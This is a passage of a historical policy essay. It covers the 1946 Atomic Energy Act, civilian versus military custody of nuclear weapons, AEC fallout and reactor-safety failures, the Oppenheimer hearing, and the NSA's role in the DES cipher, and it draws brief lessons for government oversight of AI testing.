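The committee changed the bill's treatment of information more than it changed the commission itself. McMahon's original section 9, titled "Dissemination of Information," divided knowledge into two kinds. Anyone could share basic scientific information, which covered results, but the commission could restrict related technical information, which covered the processes for achieving those results. For example, the fact that a slow neutron can split uranium-235 would be basic science, while a method of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium would be technical.

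Patterson told the committee that the Espionage Act was too weak to enforce this restriction. It did not clearly stop a former employee from passing on military information in conversation unless prosecutors could prove subversive intent, and it did not cover discoveries that private people made on their own.

In April the committee retitled the section "Control of Information," dropped the distinction between science and technique, and removed the declaration that free dissemination was the leading principle. A new clause in the bill's opening statement made every other aim subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security." Hewlett attributes the shift partly to the spy revelations, but adds that the senators had been more cautious than the scientists from the start.

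The new section created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Data left the category only when the commission determined that publishing it would not harm the common defense and security.

Under the ordinary classification system, which rests on presidential orders, an official decides that a particular document should be secret. Restricted Data needs no such decision. If an engineer thinks of a better way to enrich uranium, the idea is secret from the moment it exists. People later called such information "born classified." According to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the 1946 law was the first US statute to establish a program for restricting information.

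Congress did not say whether restricted data included ideas that private citizens developed without government help. In 1947 the attorney general told the AEC that it probably did, but that an amendment would remove the doubt. Congress did not amend the law to settle the point. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Government lawyers argued that even public information could become restricted when a writer combined it. A federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. The government dropped the case later that year, after other publications had printed similar material, so higher courts never settled the question.

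The 1946 Act did keep a sentence in favor of openness, which directed the commission to permit and encourage the spread of scientific information because progress depends on a "free interchange of ideas and criticisms." But data in the restricted category stayed secret unless the commission acted to release it.

The AEC was therefore only partly a civilian agency in the usual sense. Civilians led it, but much of its work was secret by default, and making bombs was one of its main jobs. Congress had treated civilian leadership and openness as separate questions, and the scientists who wanted both got only civilian leadership.

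### The House vote

The Senate passed the bill on June 1, 1946. In the House, conservatives charged that it was a liberal plot to give the bomb's secret to the Soviet Union. They proposed barring the commission from declassifying military information, requiring a unanimous commission vote to release any Restricted Data, and returning the whole project to the military for five years.

Hewlett reports that the House or a later House-Senate conference removed most of these amendments, usually by small margins. The bill came close to failing, as a motion to send it back to committee lost by only nine votes. The House then passed it on July 20 by 265 votes to 79, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia article.

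One amendment that survived allowed the death penalty for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, but only if a jury recommended it. Someone who disclosed data only to help another country could get 20 years in prison, twice the term the scientists had protested in the May-Johnson bill. Truman signed the Act on August 1.

### How the law set up the commission

The president appointed the AEC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent. After an initial period, they served staggered five-year terms so that no president could quickly replace all of them. The final law gave Truman less control than McMahon's first version had offered, because it let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

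The Act does not explicitly require commissioners to be civilians, but it bars them from having any other job, and an older law already kept serving officers out of civil posts. Congress exempted only one position, the director of the commission's Division of Military Application, who had to be a member of the armed forces. Three other divisions handled research, production and engineering. A general manager, also appointed by the president, ran the administration, and a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians advised on science.

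The commission controlled atomic technology far more completely than any AI tester controls a model. It owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity. The president had to transfer the Army's atomic weapons, laboratories and technical records to the commission. Private companies could operate the plants under contract, but the commission could inspect their work, and their employees needed an FBI background investigation before they could see Restricted Data.

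The president decided the largest military questions. Each year he set how much fissionable material the commission should produce, and it could make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He could also order it to hand weapons over to the armed forces, so civilian custody of the bombs could end without a vote in Congress. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that the law did not address who could order the use of the bombs.

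Congress also created an unusually strong committee to oversee the commission, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed," and every bill mainly about atomic energy went through it. It could hire its own experts and compel witnesses to testify. The commission also sent Congress a report each January and July, but most members could not see the secret information behind it. When the commission took over from the Army in January 1947, outside scrutiny of its secret work depended largely on the committee's 18 members.

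## What did civilian control of atomic energy achieve, and where did it fail?

The AEC ran the American atomic program from January 1947 to January 1975. Its civilian leaders helped keep the decision to use the bomb in the president's hands, and they funded much open science and medicine. But they lost possession of the weapons, misled the public about radioactive fallout, revoked their best-known adviser's security clearance after an unfair hearing, and judged the safety of an industry they were supposed to promote.

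### How the military got the bombs

"Custody" here means physical possession of the weapons. When the AEC took over from the Army, it had about 13 unassembled bombs and no team ready to assemble them. The Defense Department's declassified *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) says Truman was shocked to learn this at a White House briefing in April 1947.

On July 21, 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the armed forces the atomic stockpile. Forrestal argued that the people who would have to use the bomb should hold it and train with it, and that splitting responsibility between two agencies could cause fatal confusion in an attack. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the bomb was a unique weapon with worldwide political consequences. He also thought the AEC could maintain and improve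 the weapons more efficiently if it kept them. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, considered them too complicated for soldiers to look after.

Truman refused two days later. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that he had told Forrestal he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. It also reports that Truman told Forrestal the coming election had influenced the decision, and that the budget director, James Webb, dreaded giving atomic bombs to military services that were feuding with one another.

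The AEC kept legal custody of the weapons, but the military was soon doing most of the work of looking after them. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had 11 employees and the military had about 500 people guarding, inspecting and maintaining the weapons. In March 1951 AEC chairman Gordon Dean called the agency's custody an empty concept.

The early bombs were easy to hand over in stages because each had a large non-nuclear assembly and a small nuclear capsule, which a crew inserted before use. In the summer of 1950, as the Korean War began, Truman let the military store the large assemblies in Britain and on Guam while the AEC kept the capsules at home. In April 1951 he gave the Air Force nine complete bombs. Dean learned of the request indirectly and called the White House, but found that Truman had already decided. In June 1953 Eisenhower released capsules to match the assemblies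 on Guam and aboard ships.

The shares below are calculated from Wainstein and colleagues' counts of the weapons each side held at the end of each fiscal year, in June.

| Year | AEC | Defense Department | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
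| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The Defense Department history gives a higher share for 1959, about 82%. That figure may include weapons that Eisenhower had approved for transfer but the AEC had not yet delivered.

From 1955 the AEC tried to keep custody of the largest weapons, those above 600 kilotons (roughly 40 times the Hiroshima bomb), by posting civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained that the arrangement served no real purpose, and that a civilian aboard a warship might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In 1956 the AEC agreed to let the ships' and bases' commanding officers act as its custodians, which gave military officers custody of bombs the AEC was supposed to keep out of military hands.

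Eisenhower ended that arrangement in February 1959 by giving the military every weapon already at its bases and on its ships. Two years later the AEC controlled less than 10% of the stockpile, according to an AEC paper that a White House aide passed to the national security adviser (Belk, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). By the paper's account, concerted efforts to invoke civilian control had ended in the spring of 1956. By fiscal year 1966 the AEC held about 6% of the stockpile. It then proposed giving up the rest, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year, and President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

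The historian Wellerstein (2012) points out in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that no single decision ended civilian custody. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, American planners wanted to be able to strike within minutes. Later AEC commissioners fought less hard for civilian custody than Lilienthal had. Newer weapons also came as sealed units, with no separate capsule for the AEC to keep. Wellerstein adds that the designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had still been a priority.

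The president kept the authority to use nuclear weapons after custody of them passed from the AEC to the military. The AEC had needed presidential authority to release a weapon, and the military needed it to fire one lawfully. But Eisenhower loosened that control in 1956 by giving advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States. In the 1960s the government tightened it again with permissive action links, locks that stop a crew from arming a weapon without the right code. The AEC's weapons laboratories developed these locks, which did part of the job that AEC custodians had once done in person.

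A civilian AI tester could lose control in a similar way if it stayed formally in charge of cyber tests while NSA specialists ran them.

### What the AEC said about fallout

The United States set off nearly 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. The AEC ran the test site and was also the main source of public information about its dangers. In the 1950s, it gave people living nearby a booklet that advised them not to worry about fallout.

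In the spring and summer of 1953, ranchers downwind of the site lost thousands of sheep. Harold Knapp, a former member of the AEC's fallout staff, later told Congress that 11,710 sheep had grazed in the affected area. According to Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*, Knapp counted 1,420 pregnant ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs among the dead and named fallout as the main cause. The AEC had publicly said it was "evident that radioactivity from atomic tests was not responsible."

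Some veterinarians who examined the animals for the government had suspected otherwise. The ranchers sued and lost in 1956. In 1982 the same judge threw out his ruling, finding that government officials had deceived the court, but an appeals court disagreed and restored it. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce held four hearings in 1979, and its report, *The forgotten guinea pigs* (1980), concluded that officials had disregarded and suppressed evidence of harm to both animals and people.

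For people living farther away, the main danger was milk. The explosions released iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that settled on pastures across the country. Cows ate the grass, children drank the milk, and the iodine collected in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. A child's thyroid is smaller than an adult's, so the same amount of iodine gives it a larger dose. Half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days, so most of the exposure came within two months of a test.

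From 1951 on, the AEC warned film manufacturers about expected fallout, because radioactive dust fogged their film. It had no similar program for dairies. In the early 1960s Knapp, who was still on the AEC's staff, calculated that children near the site could have received far larger thyroid doses from milk than the AEC had acknowledged. Some of his superiors resisted publication, but the AEC released the study in 1963.

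Congress asked for a full accounting in 1983, and the National Cancer Institute delivered it in 1997. Its director told the Senate that 90 of the tests had released about 150 million curies of iodine-131 (Klausner, 1997, *Estimated Exposures and Thyroid Doses Received by the American People from Iodine-131*). The average thyroid dose for the 160 million people in the country was about 2 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), as much as natural background radiation delivers in 20 years. People under 20 received about 10 rad on average, and young children who drank milk from a backyard cow or goat could receive much more.

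The cancer institute estimated that the doses would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, with a central estimate of 49,000. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reviewed that work in *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999) and judged that the true number was probably in the lower part of the range, because cancer records showed little sign of a widespread increase. The type of thyroid cancer that radiation usually causes is rarely fatal, and about 90% of patients are alive 30 years after diagnosis.

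Judging the AEC as if it had these figures in 1953 would be unfair. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council note that scientists did not fully recognize the effects of iodine-131 in the 1950s. Monitors measured total radioactivity, not iodine alone, at fewer than 100 places. The AEC also did not keep everything hidden. Klausner told the senators that published estimates from the 1960s put children's doses at 4 to 120 rad, close to the 1997 results. In the early years, the AEC was at fault for giving people firm assurances that its thin data could not support. It had a strong motive to do so, because public alarm could have stopped the tests.

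The military was sometimes a better source of information than the AEC. In March 1959 Senator Clinton Anderson, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made public a Defense Department report showing that fallout was coming down from the upper atmosphere much faster than the AEC had predicted. The report had been classified until the committee pressed for its release.

Civilian health officials were slow too. Newspapers revealed in 1997 that the cancer institute had finished most of its study about six years before publishing it. The institute had presented its methods and early results at open scientific meetings in the meantime, but those would have reached few of the people who drank milk in the 1950s.

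### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer led Los Alamos during the war and then chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until 1952. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, but Truman went ahead with the bomb.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former staff director of the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets, and the AEC, now under Lewis Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its charges covered his prewar association with Communist friends and relatives, false statements to wartime security officers, and opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

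Most of this was already known. General Groves had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 over the doubts of the Army's security officers, and the AEC had reviewed the FBI's file in 1947 and left the clearance in place. The main addition since then was Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb, which he had given at the AEC's request.

A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed what it learned to Strauss. The AEC's lawyer could read secret files that the defense could not see, and Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, who had no clearance, had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on June 29, though it could have avoided a verdict by letting Oppenheimer's consulting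 contract expire the next day.

Most of the commissioners said they were judging Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his views on the hydrogen bomb. But the board had faulted his lack of enthusiasm for the weapon. Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the commission, dissented.

This way of judging people came from the 1946 act, which told the commissioners to consider the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who would see restricted data. Under such a test, an official asks whether a person might be a risk, and doubt counts against the person. Intelligence officers would have found the approach familiar, but here civilian commissioners applied it to a scientist whose job was to give them independent advice. Any later adviser who opposed a weapon had reason to fear the same treatment.

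In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's records, vacated the commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer because it had broken its own rules. Her order found the process unfair but did not decide whether he should have had a clearance. In *Oppenheimer*, Wellerstein (2022) called him "vacated but not vindicated." The order came 68 years after the hearing and 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

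### Promoting and policing nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors by letting private companies build and own them under AEC licenses. The AEC now had to encourage companies to enter a risky new business and decide whether their plants were safe, while still making the nation's bombs.

The conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it showed almost immediately. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build the Fermi reactor, an experimental design, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own panel of outside safety experts reported in a letter that it had too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld the letter and issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the company could settle the open questions before it applied to operate the plant. But by that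 stage a company has spent heavily on its plant, and a regulator that wants the industry to grow will find it very hard to refuse an operating license.

Congress responded to the secrecy by requiring the AEC to publish the safety panel's reports. Labor unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

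The AEC's promotion of nuclear power also affected what it published. In 1957 it released a study estimating that the worst plausible reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When an update in the mid-1960s found worse consequences, partly because reactors had become much larger, the AEC withheld it until 1973.

A less visible problem was that the division that developed and promoted new reactors also controlled the budget for safety research, so the AEC's regulators had to ask it to pay for the experiments they needed. The division preferred to spend on a reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. Tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling standards, and some said they had been pressured to keep quiet.

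The AEC had tried to separate regulation from promotion. From 1961, its director of regulation reported to the commissioners, not to the general manager who ran the promotional work. The regulators also sometimes opposed projects. In 1964 they objected to a plant that a California utility wanted to build beside the San Andreas Fault, and the utility dropped it. But the same five commissioners still oversaw both regulation and promotion, and Congress expected them to develop a nuclear industry.

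In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, decided in July 1971, a federal appeals court exposed the weakness. The case concerned a nuclear plant on Chesapeake Bay, where residents worried about the hot water it would discharge. A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to weigh environmental harm before acting. The AEC's rules let its licensing boards ignore environmental harm other than radiation unless someone raised it at the hearing. The rules also required the boards to accept other agencies' standards on matters such as water quality without weighing the damage themselves.

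The judges held that this approach "makes a mockery of the Act." They ruled that the AEC had to examine environmental costs itself at every important stage of licensing, whether or not anyone complained. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal and told the industry that the AEC's job was to serve the public, not to fight the companies' battles.

Congress went further with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and got its own office for safety research. Reactor development and nuclear weapons went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The oil crisis was another reason for the change, since President Ford wanted a single agency for energy research.

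The split legally separated regulating nuclear power from promoting it, but people's habits changed more slowly. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived among the new regulators. CAISI tests AI models inside a department that also promotes American AI, so it has not had even that legal separation.

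### The case for the commission

The AEC's defenders can point first to the years when the United States had few bombs and no agreed policy for using them. Wainstein and colleagues describe how in 1948 military leaders could not get a clear answer on whether, when or against what targets a president would use the bomb. Truman wanted to leave the question open, and civilian custody helped him do so, because the military had to ask him for the weapons and an informed official outside the armed forces could argue against each request. Wellerstein grants that the AEC did not keep the stockpile to a reasonable size, but suspects that a more casual attitude toward atomic strikes in the early years could have led to disaster. Nobody can test that claim, but Truman did listen to Lilienthal and refuse Forrestal's request at the height of the Berlin crisis.

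The AEC also built a large civilian research system. It turned the wartime laboratories into permanent institutions, founded new ones and funded university research in physics, biology and medicine. The foreword to an official history by Buck credits this work with spreading nuclear technology through science, medicine and industry, but acknowledges that the AEC concentrated on weapons first.

Medical isotopes, radioactive materials that doctors use to find and treat disease, are the clearest benefit. Iodine-131, the same substance that contaminated milk, can treat an overactive thyroid or thyroid cancer. The Army deserves some of the credit because it shipped the first isotope to a hospital in August 1946, before the AEC existed, but the AEC greatly expanded the supply. In the late 1950s, the AEC's Brookhaven laboratory developed a convenient source of technetium-99m, which hospitals now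 use in tens of millions of scans a year.

Civilian control gave the president an independent source of advice and supported research that an army would have had less reason to support. It did not ensure that the AEC was candid, gave people a fair hearing, or judged its own projects reliably. Outsiders had to check the AEC, and they did so fastest where the law let them see what it was doing. Reactor licensing was partly public, and a court overturned the AEC's environmental rules within a year of their adoption. But the AEC's fallout records and the FBI's surveillance of Oppenheimer's defense were secret, and the people harmed waited decades for an official account.

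## What did the NSA do to the Data Encryption Standard?

Like the AEC, the NSA has a dual mission. It both breaks codes and protects them. In the mid-1970s it advised the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, on a code for civilian use, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. By its own later account, the NSA helped IBM strengthen the inner workings of the design and pressed the company to shorten the key. Critics at the time suspected that the NSA had weakened both.

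### Ciphers, keys and brute force

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. In a computer, the key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. A two-bit key can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys.

An eavesdropper who knows the encryption procedure but not the key can try every key until one works, which is called a brute-force search. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) described how a machine would do this. The eavesdropper needs a short piece of the original message and its scrambled version. The machine scrambles the original piece with the first key, compares the result with the scrambled version, and moves on to the next key if they differ. A thousand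 such units working in parallel, each with its own share of the keys, finish a thousand times sooner than one. On average, the right key turns up about halfway through the search.

If a cipher is well designed, nobody can find a way to break it that is much faster than trying every possible key, so its strength depends on the length of the key.

### Why the bureau turned to the NSA

The Brooks Act of 1965 gave NBS the job of setting computer standards for the federal government. Ruth Davis, who ran its computer institute, wanted a single public cipher to protect agencies' unclassified data. Banks needed a cipher too, to protect early cash machines. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that a thief who tapped the line could copy the message that approved a withdrawal and keep resending it until the machine was empty. Coppersmith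 was on the IBM team that set out to solve this problem for a banking customer.

NBS had few people to ask for advice. In 1976 it counted fewer than 50 cryptography researchers outside the NSA, and only four or five colleges that taught cryptography (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, 1977). Almost all of the government's experts worked at the NSA, so NBS asked the NSA to evaluate the ciphers that companies and researchers submitted.

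The first public call for ciphers, in May 1973, produced nothing that met the bureau's criteria. A second call in August 1974 brought in an IBM design descended from Lucifer, a family of ciphers by IBM researcher Horst Feistel. The evaluators found no other submission acceptable.

By then the NSA was also helping to develop the cipher it was evaluating. Thomas Johnson's internal history of the agency, since declassified, describes how this happened. After the first call failed, the NSA started work on a cipher of its own. Then Howard Rosenblum, one of its deputy directors, discovered that Walter Tuchman's group at IBM was modifying Lucifer. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work on the modification with its staff.

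NSA scientists also moved back and forth between the NSA and NBS while they worked on the standard. Dennis Branstad, who coordinated the project for NBS, had worked at the NSA before 1973, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the project.

### The tables that IBM would not explain

DES scrambles 64 bits at a time, enough for eight typed characters. It splits them into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. In each round, it combines one half with some bits of the key, passes the result through eight substitution tables, and mixes the output into the other half. The halves then swap places. Each table, known as an S-box, replaces six bits with four.

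The rest of the cipher only shuffles bits and adds them together. If the tables also worked by addition, an eavesdropper could write the whole cipher as a set of equations and solve them for the key. The tables prevent that, so they were the obvious place to hide a "trap door," a secret weakness that would let anyone who knew about it read the messages.

NBS published every entry in the tables in March 1975, but not the reasons for choosing them. At a bureau workshop in September 1976, a participant from Bell Labs remarked that the entries looked constructed, not random. Tuchman agreed that they were constructed, and said random tables would have made the cipher weaker. But IBM's design principles had turned out to match some that the government considered classified, and the NSA had asked the company not to reveal them. The NSA had also asked IBM to withhold the details of the attacks the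 company had tried against its own cipher. Those attacks took 17 staff-years and found no shortcut.

John Scantlin's company, Lexar, was considering DES to protect large money transfers. Scantlin told the workshop that his staff understood "how the algorithm works, but not why it works," and grew more uneasy the more they studied the tables. They had found a way to cut a brute-force search by about half. This was too little to matter in practice, but it made them wonder what else was there. Scantlin also complained that secrecy gave IBM an advantage in manufacturing the chips. The workshop's chairman, Julian Bigelow, replied that any manufacturer could build DES from the published description.

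Robert Morris of Bell Labs trusted the cipher more but was still "shocked by the reluctance to talk" about the tables. NBS had required that the cipher's security depend only on keeping the key secret, and DES met that requirement because the whole procedure was public. But outsiders could not check the reasoning behind the design, and to rule out a trap door they would have had to think of every possible attack themselves.

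Most people at the workshop accepted Tuchman's explanation, and the consensus was that NBS should adopt DES while research on its strength continued. Even Martin Hellman of Stanford, the most persistent critic, was willing to agree that DES was probably the best standard available, though he still wanted the secret material declassified.

### The argument over 56 bits

Critics could discuss the key length without secret information. The table below shows how long it would take to try every key at a trillion keys a second, the speed of a machine with a million chips that each try a million keys a second.

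| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | about 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | about 213 days |

Cutting the key from 64 bits to 56 makes a search of all possible keys 256 times shorter, and cutting it from 64 to 48 makes the search more than 65,000 times shorter.

Hellman and Whitfield Diffie, a colleague at Stanford, estimated the cost of such a machine. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalled first guessing that $650 million would buy a machine that could break DES in a week. By the time they published their paper in June 1977, they had lowered the estimate to $20 million for a machine that could do it in a day. A large company or almost any government could have afforded that.

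NBS and IBM considered this far too low. In August 1976, the bureau had asked engineers from the computer industry to estimate the cost of the same kind of machine. The engineers concluded that one able to finish the search in a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. On the bureau's own test equipment, which tried one key at a time, the search would have taken about 17,000 years. Tuchman put the cost nearer $200 million and doubted that anyone would build the machine. Hellman answered that the cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so a standard meant to last for decades needed a longer key.

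Some objections to a longer key were practical. NBS reported that Motorola expected even a 10% increase in the chip's complexity to delay production by about two years. The workshop's mathematics group concluded that 56 bits was adequate, 64 would have been better, and 48 would have been unacceptable. Morris thought DES was secure enough for any ordinary business, but not against an opponent with political or military aims.

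Hellman also told the workshop he had received information that the NSA had set the key size. An NBS official replied that it was wrong to assume impropriety without evidence.

### What the Senate found and what the NSA later disclosed

Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated in late 1977, interviewing people at the NSA, NBS, IBM and elsewhere. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) largely cleared the NSA. It concluded that IBM had designed the cipher and made all the important decisions, and that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way." But it reported that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" in developing the S-boxes.

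These findings are consistent only if key length does not count as part of the design. The full study behind the committee's summary was classified, so the committee was also asking skeptics to trust another secret document.

The internal history gives the NSA's motives, which the Senate summary left out. Some NSA officials opposed helping NBS at all, fearing that foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists would use a good public cipher. Others pointed out that the Soviet Union was intercepting phone calls from American government offices and defense companies on a large scale. They argued that protecting American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones, and they won.

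The NSA then turned to what Johnson called "minimizing the damage." It wanted a cipher that would withstand everything except a massive brute-force search, but that an attacker with very sophisticated and expensive equipment could still break. According to the NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes and the rest of the procedure, while trying to persuade the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits.

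The NSA had therefore asked for the key length that the bureau's workshop judged unacceptable. In Johnson's account, the NSA negotiated the length with IBM rather than with the civilian agency responsible for the standard. Hellman had been largely right about the key, though the NSA had not simply dictated its length.

According to the Senate committee, the NSA recommended that the Federal Reserve use DES for transferring money, which suggests that the agency did not think the cipher worthless. That advice would make sense if the NSA believed that very few opponents could afford to search for the key. It probably wanted a cipher that would stop criminals and most foreign governments but perhaps not the NSA itself.

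### What the tables were for

The explanation for the S-boxes came from two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir. They began studying a method called differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and published it in the early 1990s. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* describes it as the first published attack that could break the full 16-round cipher with less work than trying half the keys.

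The attacker must be able to choose messages and have a machine encrypt them with the secret key. The attacker submits two messages that differ in a few known bits. Because the cipher adds the same key bits to both, their difference doesn't change, and the attacker can follow it into an S-box without knowing the key. If the S-box's table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can guess the difference entering the next round. If the guess holds through nearly all the rounds, the attacker can work out part of the key.

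An S-box resists the attack if it makes each guess unreliable. For any given input difference, its 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs, each producing one of 16 output differences. Coppersmith disclosed in 1994 that IBM's rules allowed at most 8 of the 32 pairs to produce the same output difference. The attacker's best guess at a single S-box is therefore right at most one time in four. Other rules forced differences to spread, so an attacker had to guess correctly at many S-boxes in a row. After ten S-boxes, the chance of success is at best about one in a million.

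IBM's designers knew about the attack by 1974 and built the tables to resist it. As a result, Biham and Shamir's method needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, all scrambled by the machine under attack, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. Coppersmith was one of the designers and had a reputation to defend, but the figure came from Biham and Shamir, who had no stake in DES.

Accounts differ on how much credit the NSA deserves. Coppersmith credits the IBM team with the defense and mentions only technical advice from the agency. According to NIST's history, the NSA recommended changes, and Tuchman altered the tables to meet a security requirement that had been new to the IBM group. The Senate committee's phrase "indirectly assisted" falls between the two. None of these accounts supports the suspicion that the NSA weakened the tables.

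The secrecy also protected a technique, differential cryptanalysis, that works against many ciphers. Coppersmith writes that IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA because publishing the design rules would have revealed the technique to other countries. Ciphers whose designers did not know about it were at risk. FEAL, designed by the Japanese telephone company NTT, was among the first to be broken when academics discovered the technique for themselves.

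### What happened to the key

The DES key resisted search for about 20 years. It was clearly vulnerable by 1994, when *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In 1997 volunteers who linked their computers over the internet won a public contest by finding a DES key in about five months. A second group found one in 39 days in early 1998.

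That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, and two companies broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine they had built for the purpose. It tried about 92 billion keys a second, and the whole project cost less than $250,000, according to the builders' *DES Key Search Project*. NIST gives a cost of about $130,000, which may cover only the hardware. The machine found the key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys, while an average search would have taken four and a half days. In January 1999 the machine and a network of personal computers together found a key in 22 hours, as Landau reports.

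The bargain over key length mattered a great deal. The same machine would have taken about 51 minutes to try every 48-bit key and more than six years to try every 64-bit key.

The 1998 machine did not prove Diffie and Hellman right about costs in 1977. NBS's engineers had predicted that nobody could run a one-day search before 1990, and no public evidence contradicts them. The Senate committee had reported that most scientists it consulted considered DES adequate for five to ten years, and they also seem to have been right. But the critics had warned that some data would stay sensitive for longer, and that a standard would be hard to replace once companies had bought equipment for it. When the NSA itself proposed a more sophisticated replacement in 1987, the banks, which had already spent heavily on DES, asked it to leave the standard alone.

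Users who needed more protection could run each block of data through DES three times with two or three keys. NBS and Tuchman had known of this option in the 1970s, but the bureau did not stress it when it publicly answered the critics. NIST later replaced DES with the Advanced Encryption Standard, which it chose through an open competition.

### The cost of keeping the reasons secret

The NSA's help gave DES stronger tables but a shorter key. Outsiders could see from the start that the key was short, but not that the NSA had wanted it even shorter. They learned only in the early 1990s that the tables were sound. Until then, anyone who guessed that the NSA had weakened the key had good reason to suspect the tables too.

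The two secrets had different justifications. Explaining the tables would have revealed a method of attack that other countries might not have known. Admitting that the NSA had argued for a shorter key would not have revealed a method, but foreign users would have learned that the agency hoped to read their messages. Banks and civilian agencies could also have decided for themselves whether to trust the NSA's advice, given that interest.

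People were more suspicious because Congress had recently investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society warning that publishing papers on cryptography might break export rules. Some researchers wondered whether the government might arrest them, though the Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted alone. Johnson concedes that the committee's favorable verdict "hardly quieted the academic uproar" over DES. The dispute over who should control civilian cryptography continued into the 1980s, and Congress tried to settle it with the Computer Security Act of 1987.

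The dispute also drew many people into the field, and NIST credits DES with starting much of the research on encryption outside the military. Academics now had a serious cipher to study, because NBS had published all of it, including the tables, even though it could not publish the reasoning. This allowed them to eventually rediscover the secret attack and clear the tables of suspicion. The classified AI test under Executive Order 14409 gives outside researchers nothing comparable to examine.

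## Did the Computer Security Act of 1987 keep civilian standards out of the NSA's hands?

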